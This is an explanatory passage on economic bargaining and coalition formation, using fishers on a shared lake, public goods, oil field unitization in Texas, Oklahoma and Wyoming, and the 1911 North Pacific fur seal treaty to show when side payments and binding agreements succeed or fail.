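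Now suppose Alfredo and Bob make an agreement and Diego stays out. The pair choose their efforts as one owner of two boats would, so the lake has only two competitors. In equilibrium, the pair put in 4 units of effort between them and Diego puts in 4. Each side earns 16, so Diego gets 16 while Alfredo and Bob get 8 each.

So the pair would have done better with no agreement, and Diego does better than if he had joined them. The pair lose because efforts on the lake are substitutes, so Diego fishes more when they fish less. If he had stayed at 3 units, they would have cut their total effort from 6 to 4.5 and earned 10.1 each.

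With five fishers, an agreement has to include all of them before its members gain anything, since four who agree earn only what they would earn without an agreement:

| Fishers who agree, out of five | Each member earns | Each outsider earns |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 4 |
| Two | 2.88 | 5.76 |
| Three | 3 | 9 |
| Four | 4 | 16 |
| All five | 7.2 | – |

*Equilibrium Binding Agreements* (Ray and Vohra, 1997) draws on a general version of this result from Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), who studied mergers between Cournot's competing producers. They showed that if fewer than 80 percent of the firms in a market merge and the rest stay separate, the merged firms earn less on average than before. The required share is higher in larger groups. For the members to gain, 9 out of 10 fishers have to agree, or 92 out of 100.

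If efforts are complements, an agreement among some of the players can help its members, because outsiders respond in the way the members want. Take four people who each gain from working alongside the others, as in Golub's networks. A person who puts in eᵢ gets

10eᵢ + 0.05eᵢE − eᵢ²/2,

where E is the total effort of the other three. Without an agreement, each puts in 11.8. If three of them agree to do what is best for the three, they go up to 13.2, and the fourth follows part of the way, to 12. The table compares their payoffs with those of four fishers.

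| | Four fishers (substitutes) | Four co-workers (complements) |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 5.76 | 69.2 |
| Three agree: each member | 5.33 | 70.2 |
| Three agree: the outsider | 16 | 71.8 |
| All four agree | 9 | 71.4 |

The fishers have far more to gain than the co-workers from staying out of an agreement among the other three. Yet the fishers' agreement is the safer one, because three fishers who lose by their agreement will not keep it for long. The three co-workers gain from theirs, so the fourth can rely on them to continue and do slightly better by staying out. (If the link between their efforts were 0.1 instead of 0.05, joining would pay slightly more.)

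### What a player who leaves should expect

Diego earns 16 only if Alfredo and Bob keep their agreement after he leaves. They get 8 each from it, and either could get 9 by ending it. If either does, Diego also earns 9, which is less than the 12 he gave up, so he stays in if he foresees this.

Ray and Vohra turned this reasoning into a definition. They divide the players into groups whose members can make any binding agreement with one another. Each group chooses its efforts as a best response to the other groups. The result is an equilibrium binding agreement if no part of any group would gain by breaking away, given what the others would do next.

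To work out what the others would do, Ray and Vohra begin with the case in which every player is alone. Nobody can split off, so the ordinary Nash equilibrium is stable. They then consider larger and larger groups. A threat to break away counts only if it leads to a stable division of the players. If reaching that division requires other players to leave too, they must have their own reasons to leave. If several stable divisions are possible, the player who leaves first expects the best of them.

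Two fishers hold together under this definition, since a fisher who leaves gets 16 instead of 18. Three and four also hold together, but five do not. If one of the five leaves, the other four could stay together and earn 4 each, but they do better by splitting into two pairs. The lake then has three competitors who earn 9 each, so each member of a pair gets 4.5. The fisher who left gets 9, compared with 7.2 under the full agreement. The pairs are stable because a fisher who left one of them would cause the other to dissolve too, and everyone would end up with 4. With one fisher out and the rest in pairs, the five together earn 27 instead of 36.

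A clause that cancels the agreement unless all five sign would not prevent this, because the four who are left can still write new contracts in pairs.

Ray and Vohra checked groups of up to nine players and found that everyone stays in the agreement in groups of two, three, four and nine, but not in groups of five to eight. So a larger group is not always harder to keep together. A group's stability depends on whether the players who remain after someone leaves can form a stable smaller agreement. Ray and Vohra suspected that the pattern repeats as groups grow, but did not prove it.

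Their example of a shared good shows the pattern more clearly. Suppose people can pay for a park, and a park that costs y is worth √y to each of them. If a group of s people does what is best for its members, it will spend s²/4. Each member then gains s/4 after paying, while everyone outside the group gains s/2 without paying.

| People who pay for the park | Gain to each of them | Gain to each outsider |
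|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 |

In a group of three, a person gains 1 by leaving and 0.75 by staying. The other two will keep paying, because neither can do better than 0.5 by leaving too, so the group of three breaks up. In a group of four, a person who leaves cannot expect the other three to stay together, because one of them would also gain by leaving. Only a pair would remain, and the first person to leave would gain 1, the same as by staying. The group of four therefore stays together. Groups of five, six and seven fail because a person who leaves can expect four others to stay together. In this example, everyone joins only if the number of people is a power of two.

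Ray and Vohra's definition allows groups to split but never to merge again. This matters for the five fishers, who could all gain by making a new agreement after the split and sharing the missing 9. Ray and Vohra call this a serious issue that their model leaves out.

### Can people bargain their way to efficiency?

Economists often summarize Coase's argument as saying that people who can bargain freely and make binding agreements will reach an efficient outcome. Dixit and Olson (1997), in *Does Voluntary Participation Undermine the Coase Theorem?*, object that people must also be free not to bargain. In their two-stage game, each person first decides separately whether to take part, and then the participants bargain efficiently. When the game is applied to a shared good, its outcomes range from extremely inefficient to fully efficient, but the efficient outcome can break down if taking part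 has even a very small cost.

Suppose a streetlight costs 1 and each of ten neighbours values it at 0.26. If exactly four come to a meeting, they buy the light for 0.25 each and gain 0.01 each. None of the four would do better by staying at home, because the remaining three would value the light at only 0.78 in total and would not buy it. The other six get the light for free, so they have no reason to come. Four people attending and six staying at home is therefore an equilibrium, and it is efficient because the light gets bought.

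Now suppose that attending the meeting takes time worth 0.02. If four people come, each loses 0.01. If five or more come, each pays less for the light, but any one of them could have stayed at home and had it for free. The only equilibrium in which nobody randomizes is the one where nobody comes, although the light is worth 2.6 to the ten of them together. Dixit and Olson propose a form of coercion as the remedy.

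People may be more willing to take part than this suggests. *Voluntary participation in public goods provision with Coasian bargaining* reports a laboratory experiment on Dixit and Olson's game. Groups fell short of full efficiency, but voluntary participation reduced efficiency less than the theory predicts.

In the model of *Confining the Coase Theorem* (Paltseva and Ellingsen, 2016), the outcome is always efficient with two players, but with more than two there are situations in which it never is. Players choose whether to join the negotiations, and those who join propose contracts. A contract binds only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it signs. Paltseva and Ellingsen also assume that players never settle on one equilibrium if they could settle on another that is better for all of them.

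When there are only two players, neither can free-ride on an agreement between others. If Diego stays out, Alfredo and Bob can still make an agreement, but if Alfredo and Bob are the only players and Bob stays out, there is no agreement. Jackson and Wilkie's theory of side payments gives nearly the opposite answer for the lake, where two fishers can't sustain the best outcome but three can. The answers differ because in their model nobody can stay out and each player can make binding promises alone.

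### Bringing the outsider in later

Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, defends the efficient result with an example from Ellingsen and Paltseva. Four people each have M dollars and can put any part of it into a shared fund. Every dollar in the fund pays 40 cents to each of the four. Nobody gives anything without an agreement, because a dollar returns only 40 cents to the person who gave it. If all four give everything, each gets 1.6M.

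If one of the four players stays out, the other three still do best by giving everything, because each gets 1.2M instead of M. The outsider also gets 1.2M from the fund and keeps M, for a total of 2.2M. The three cannot threaten to break up, since they all gain from their agreement.

Together the four now have 5.8M, but they would have 6.4M if the outsider also gave. Okada points out that they all have a reason to bargain again. If they split the extra 0.6M equally, each gets 0.15M more, which leaves the three original members with 1.35M each and the outsider with 2.35M. To reach this division, each original member pays the outsider 0.25M for joining.

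This makes the outcome efficient, but it also seems to reward staying out. A person who joins at the start gets 1.6M, while a person who waits to be paid gets 2.35M. If everyone expects this, nobody will want to be among the first to sign.

Okada answers that the others need not sign without the missing player. In his model, the players who take part bargain over a contract that all of them must approve. After each round, there is a small chance that the talks end permanently and the last signed contract takes effect. Otherwise, the absent players can join, and everyone bargains again with that contract as the fallback.

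Suppose one of the four players stays away from the first round of talks. If the other three sign a contract to give everything, each gets 1.2M if the talks then end and can expect 1.35M if there is another round. If they sign nothing, each gets M if the talks end. If there is another round, all four still have only M to fall back on, so they can expect to split the gains equally and get 1.6M each. The three therefore do better to wait if the chance that the talks end is below 5/9. The player who stayed away then gets 1.6M a round later, or only M if the talks end, and would have done better to come at the start.

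Okada proves that if the chance of the talks ending is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which everyone joins in the first round. He also proves that if adding people to a group always raises the combined payoff of the members and the newcomers, everyone eventually joins in every equilibrium where players respond only to the current members and contract.

Okada's result about all equilibria doesn't hold if each contract lasts only one round and the players then start again from scratch. Hyndman and Ray (2007), in *Coalition Formation with Binding Agreements*, study permanent agreements that players can change only with the consent of everyone who signed. They prove that three players reach an efficient outcome even if agreements affect outsiders, but the result doesn't extend to all games with four players.

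Some people can gain by staying away while a group provides a good and then negotiating access to it. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2011), in *Voluntariness and the Coase Theorem*, find this for club goods, which a group can keep non-members from using. For example, once some families have built a swimming pool, letting in one more family costs them almost nothing, so they may admit it for much less than it would have paid towards construction. The outsider does better if the others cannot put off providing the good.

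### Groups that refuse to go ahead without everyone

In *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009) tested whether people will bind themselves to contribute when others can stay out. Groups of four played 20 rounds of a game with a shared fund. In each round, players first said whether they were willing to join an organization that would fine any member who gave less than everything to the fund. The willing players then voted, and the organization formed only if they all accepted it. Its members shared its cost, and it could not fine anyone else.

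If players care only about their own money, the theory's main prediction is that just enough people will join to make the organization worth having, while the rest free-ride. That would mean 50 percent participation in one version of the game and 67 percent in the other. In the experiment, between 70 and 100 percent of groups had an organization by the final rounds, and about three quarters of the organizations included all four players. Groups that could form an organization gave more to the fund than groups that could not, and they were better off even after paying for the organization.

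The players often rejected organizations that left someone out, even when members would have earned more with the organization than without it. In Okada's example, this would mean settling for M instead of 1.2M because the outsider would get 2.2M. Kosfeld and colleagues attribute these rejections to a dislike of unequal outcomes. Whatever the motive, a player who expects the others to refuse has no reason to stay out, just as Diego has none if he expects Alfredo and Bob to break up. But if someone stays out anyway, refusing leaves everyone worse off than the smaller agreement would have.

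This kind of refusal doesn't seem to work in larger groups. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025) repeated the experiment with groups of eight and twelve, and the organizations almost never formed. Fewer people were willing to bind themselves, and those who were willing struggled to agree unanimously. As in the minimum-effort game, one doubtful member is enough to stop everyone, and a larger group is more likely to contain one.

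## Disagreement over shares: private information, oil fields and fur seals

Even if nobody stays out, the players have to settle who gets what. Alfredo and Bob both want to cut their total effort to 6 units, but they can divide those units in many ways. Along the contract curve, one can gain only if the other loses. If they can't agree on a division, they go back to 4 units each.

### Dividing the gain

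John Nash proposed in 1950 that two bargainers will choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains over what each would get without an agreement. Alfredo and Bob would get 16 each without one and can earn 36 together, so Nash's solution gives them 18 each.

Suppose everyone knows that Alfredo is stubborn and will put in 6 units if there is no agreement, whatever Bob does. Without an agreement, Alfredo then earns 18 and Bob 9, as in the earlier case where Alfredo wrongly expected Bob not to fish. An agreement raises their combined earnings by 9, and the product of their gains is largest if each gains 4.5. Alfredo then puts in 3.75 units and earns 22.5, while Bob puts in 2.25 and earns 13.5.

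Bob may object that they fish the same lake with the same boats and should get 18 each. But Alfredo already gets 18 without an agreement, so he has no reason to sign that deal. His stubbornness lowers what the pair would earn without an agreement from 32 to 27, but it raises his share of the deal from 18 to 22.5. Bob has the same reason to be stubborn. If both are stubborn and the talks fail, total effort is 12 and neither earns anything.

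Kennard, Krainin and Ramsay, in *Coasian Bargaining in World Politics*, apply the same reasoning to two states that can pay each other. Each gets what it would have had without a deal, plus a share of the gain that depends on its bargaining power. Power affects only the payment, so the states choose the same efficient policy whichever is stronger. This holds if each state knows how well the other would do without a deal. A state that doesn't know this may make an offer that the other refuses, and Kennard and colleagues find that being able to make side payments sometimes makes a refusal more likely.

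### Why bargainers understate their gains

Suppose Bob owns a fishing permit that Alfredo wants to buy. The permit is worth somewhere between $0 and $120 to each of them, with every amount equally likely, and each knows only his own figure. Bob writes down an asking price and Alfredo writes down a bid. If the bid is at least as high as the asking price, Alfredo buys it for the average of the two.

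Suppose the permit is worth $54 to Alfredo, and Bob always asks for exactly what it is worth to Bob. If Alfredo bids $54, he gains $6.08 on average, counting a failed sale as zero. If he bids $36, he buys the permit less often but pays less for it, and gains $8.10 on average. So Alfredo gains by understating the permit's value to him, and Bob has the same reason to overstate its value to him.

In the equilibrium that Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found for this game, Bob asks for two thirds of his own value plus $30, and Alfredo bids two thirds of his own value plus $10. If the permit is worth $30 to Bob and $54 to Alfredo, a sale would make them $24 better off in total. But Bob asks for $50 and Alfredo bids $46, so there is no sale.

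With these strategies, they trade only if the sale would make them at least $30 better off in total. About 44 percent of worthwhile sales fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the two still get 84 percent of the possible gain.

After the failed sale, the buyer and seller can each work out the other's value from the price the other wrote down, and see that a sale at $42 would help them both. But if they expected a second chance, they would have less reason to write down reasonable prices the first time. Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, point out that the procedure works this well only if bargainers can commit to walking away from gains they know exist.

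Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other procedure solves the problem completely. They considered one seller and one buyer of a single object, each knowing only their own value for it. The two values are independent and can fall anywhere within ranges that overlap, so the traders can't be sure that a sale is worthwhile. Both care only about their average gain, either can refuse to take part, and no outsider adds money. Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure leads to a sale in every case where the buyer values the object more than the seller does, and only in those cases.

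Getting Alfredo and Bob to report their values truthfully costs money. Alfredo will be truthful if his report affects only whether he gets the permit, not what he pays. He could pay whatever Bob says the permit is worth to Bob. By the same logic, Bob should receive whatever Alfredo says it is worth to Alfredo. In the example, Alfredo would pay $30 and Bob would receive $54, so somebody else would have to supply the other $24, which is the entire gain from the sale. Averaged over all possible values, this subsidy is $20 per meeting. The traders can't cover it with an entry fee, because a buyer who hardly values the permit expects to gain almost nothing and would refuse to pay.

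The result does not hold under all conditions. If both knew that the permit was worth less than $60 to Bob and more than $60 to Alfredo, they could trade at $60 without revealing anything else. Efficient trade can also be possible if each value is one of only two amounts. For example, if the permit is worth either $1 or $4 to Bob and either $0 or $3 to Alfredo, a fixed price of $2 produces every worthwhile sale. *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, by Garratt and Pycia, shows that efficient trade is possible if the traders dislike risk enough. Even when the theorem applies, the loss may be moderate. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) proves that the loss is at most half of the possible gain if the seller's median value is below the buyer's.

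It also helps if neither person knows whether they will be buying or selling, because someone who might do either gains less by overstating or understating the value of what is being sold. Ausubel and colleagues describe a result by Cramton, Gibbons and Klemperer about partners who own something jointly and want the one who values it most to buy the other out. With two partners whose values are spread evenly over the same range, this is possible if neither owns more than 78.9 percent.

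### When everyone has to agree

Most of the agreements on effort discussed so far need more than two parties to sign. Suppose a hotel offers a village $75 per fisher to keep a bay free of boats, and every fisher has to consent. Staying out of the bay costs each fisher between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely, and only that fisher knows how much. The village divides the money equally, so a fisher consents only if their own cost is below $75.

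| Fishers in the village | Chance that the deal is worthwhile for the village | Chance that every fisher consents |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 56% |
| 5 | 97% | 24% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 6% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 0.3% |

If a large village paid more to fishers who said their costs were high, almost every fisher would claim nearly $100, because one fisher's claim would hardly affect whether the deal went through. The claims would then add up to more than the hotel's offer.

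Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, prove that if everyone must agree and people's private values are independent, then under very mild conditions the chance that the group agrees to something worthwhile goes to zero as the group grows. They also give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that agreeing would be efficient.

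### Oil fields

Oil under land with several owners is a shared resource. In the United States, oil belonged to whoever pumped it out, so each firm drilled quickly to drain its neighbours' oil as well as its own. Pumping too fast lowers the pressure underground, which traps much of the oil permanently. Firms can avoid this by letting one of them run the whole field and sharing the profits, an arrangement the industry calls unitization. An industry journal estimated in the 1940s that early unitization of one common type of field would recover two to five times as much oil as unrestrained pumping.

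Yet negotiations generally failed. Wiggins and Libecap (1985), in *Oil field unitization*, blamed this mainly on firms having different information about the value of their leases (rights to drill on a piece of land). A companion paper, *The Influence of Private Contractual Failure on Regulation* (Libecap and Wiggins, 1985), describes how the talks broke down.

The contract had to fix each firm's share permanently, because once a field had a single operator, nobody could tell which lease a barrel would have come from. But a firm learns about its own part of a field by drilling there, and its engineers have to guess what the rock is like between the wells. In the Prentice field in west Texas, estimates of the rock's porosity differed by 60 to 100 percent, which helped delay agreement for nine years. A firm that thought its lease was better than the public estimates implied could gain by waiting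 for more evidence. Side payments didn't solve the problem, because they gave every firm a reason to claim its lease was especially good.

Sometimes only some of the firms agreed. The Slaughter field in Texas ended up with 28 separate units, and the firms spent about $156 million drilling 427 extra wells along the boundaries to stop oil from moving between units.

Libecap and Wiggins compared three states with different rules. The last two columns give the percentage of each state's oil that came from fields with a single operator.

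| State | When firms could unitize | Agreement needed | 1948 | 1975 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (mostly federal land) | Before they found oil | A majority | 58% | 82% |
| Oklahoma | After they had developed the field | 63 percent, by area | 9% | 38% |
| Texas | After they had developed the field | Everyone | 0% | 20% |

On federal land, firms usually agreed to unitize before they drilled. Nobody yet knew which leases were rich, so firms could share costs and profits by area without arguing about geology. Like Cramton's partners, they didn't know which side of the bargain they would be on. Once drilling had revealed differences between leases, firms usually agreed only late in a field's life, when their estimates had converged and there was less left to save.

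Timing seems to explain the difference better than the federal rewards for joining units, such as lease extensions. The same rewards applied to older federal fields that firms had developed before unitizing, and talks there dragged on and often collapsed, as they did in Texas and Oklahoma. Salt Creek, the largest of Wyoming's fields, was one of these older fields, and its owners took 22 years after its discovery to unitize it.

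Oklahoma's 63 percent rule addressed the difficulty that Mailath and Postlewaite identified. Of 261 sampled Oklahoma units, 51 percent went ahead without everyone's approval. After allowing for the size of fields and how much of their oil was left, Libecap and Wiggins estimated that Oklahoma's policies raised the share of oil from unitized fields by an average of 37 percentage points over the period, compared with Texas.

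Drilling rules in Texas were another obstacle to agreement. The state let owners of small leases drill more wells per acre than large firms could, and one acre in the town of Kilgore had 27 producing wells. Like the stubborn Alfredo, these owners did well without an agreement, and they insisted on keeping their advantage if they joined one. They also lobbied against laws that would have forced them to join, and attempts to pass such a law in Texas failed for 26 years. Smith and Libecap's *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (2001) later identified another possible obstacle to voluntary agreements in fields that contain both oil and gas.

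### Fur seals

North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands, which in 1911 belonged to the United States, Russia and Japan. They spend much of the year at sea, where Canadian and Japanese crews hunted them. Hunters on land could choose young males that the herd could spare, but hunters at sea also killed breeding females and lost many of the seals they shot. In 1893 an international tribunal rejected the US claim to sole control of the hunt in the Bering Sea. In 1897 the United States, Russia and Japan signed the *Convention for the preservation of the fur seal and sea otter*, but it depended on Britain, which represented Canada, and never took effect because Britain disapproved.

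The same four governments finally agreed in *The Fur Seal Treaty of 1911* (1911). They banned hunting at sea, except by indigenous people in canoes without firearms, and shared the skins from the land hunt. The United States and Russia each promised 15 percent of their skins to Canada and 15 percent to Japan. Japan promised 10 percent of its own to each of the other three. The United States also paid Britain and Japan $200,000 each when the treaty took effect, as an advance on their share of the skins.

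This was a side payment of the kind that Alfredo could make to keep Bob ashore, and the four governments designed it well. Because the payment was a percentage of skins that officials could count, the governments didn't have to agree on how much hunting at sea was worth to Canada or Japan, and both countries gained if the herds grew. The United States could reduce its hunt to protect the seals, but it normally had to deliver at least 1,000 skins a year to each country, or pay each $10,000 if it stopped the hunt completely. These obligations lapsed if an official count found fewer than 100,000 seals on the American islands. If governments disagreed about the market value of skins, an umpire would decide.

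To enforce the treaty, any of the four countries could seize another's ship if it caught the crew hunting seals at sea, though only the ship's own country could put them on trial. The three countries with islands agreed to patrol the waters around their herds. All four closed their ports to seal hunters and banned imports of skins from these herds unless the skins had an official mark. This made skins taken at sea much harder to sell, even for crews from countries outside the treaty.

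The treaty had an initial term of fifteen years and lasted almost thirty. By then the herds were so large that Japan wanted to limit them. The US ambassador in Tokyo passed on Japan's notice of withdrawal in a telegram, *The Ambassador in Japan (Grew) to the Secretary of State* (Grew, 1940). Japan proposed a new agreement that would allow hunting at sea, limit the total number of seals to 850,000 and end the sharing of skins. The 1911 treaty had let the three countries with islands suspend their hunts if their herds fell below set counts, which added up to only 124,500 seals.

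Any party could leave with twelve months' notice, and the treaty ended on 23 October 1941, according to the Marine Mammal Commission, a US government agency. In a telegram that June, Grew suggested that Japan might want to retaliate for the US decision to end a trade treaty, or might expect large profits from hunting. But he noted that Japan had been asking for changes for years, and he doubted that hunting at sea would pay very well without access to the American market. The four countries signed a new convention in 1957.

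### What made the difference

Only four governments had to sign the seal treaty, while the East Texas oil field alone had about a thousand firms within three years of its discovery. Patrols could see a ship hunting seals, but nobody could watch oil move underground from one lease to another. The governments could also measure their shares by counting skins, whereas the oil firms had to agree on how much oil lay beneath each lease.

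Oil profits are as easy to split as sealskins, so both groups had a gain they could divide. A divisible gain helps, but it isn't enough if people can't agree on the figures that determine the shares. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Contracting and the Commons*, which compares Libecap's work with Elinor Ostrom's studies of communities that share resources, also lists group characteristics, information problems and proportional shares as key influences on success.

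Two cases can't show how much each of these conditions matters, because the cases differ in all of them except the divisible gain, and because one involved governments and the other mostly private firms. Comparing the oil states is more informative, but Texas also had more small firms, and those firms influenced the rules. The seal treaty has no comparison group. The herds had shrunk by 1911, so Canada and Japan may have given up less than they would have twenty years earlier, when a treaty with the same terms might have failed. Barrels and skins are also easy to count once someone has them, so both cases are weak evidence about agreements on effort that nobody can measure.
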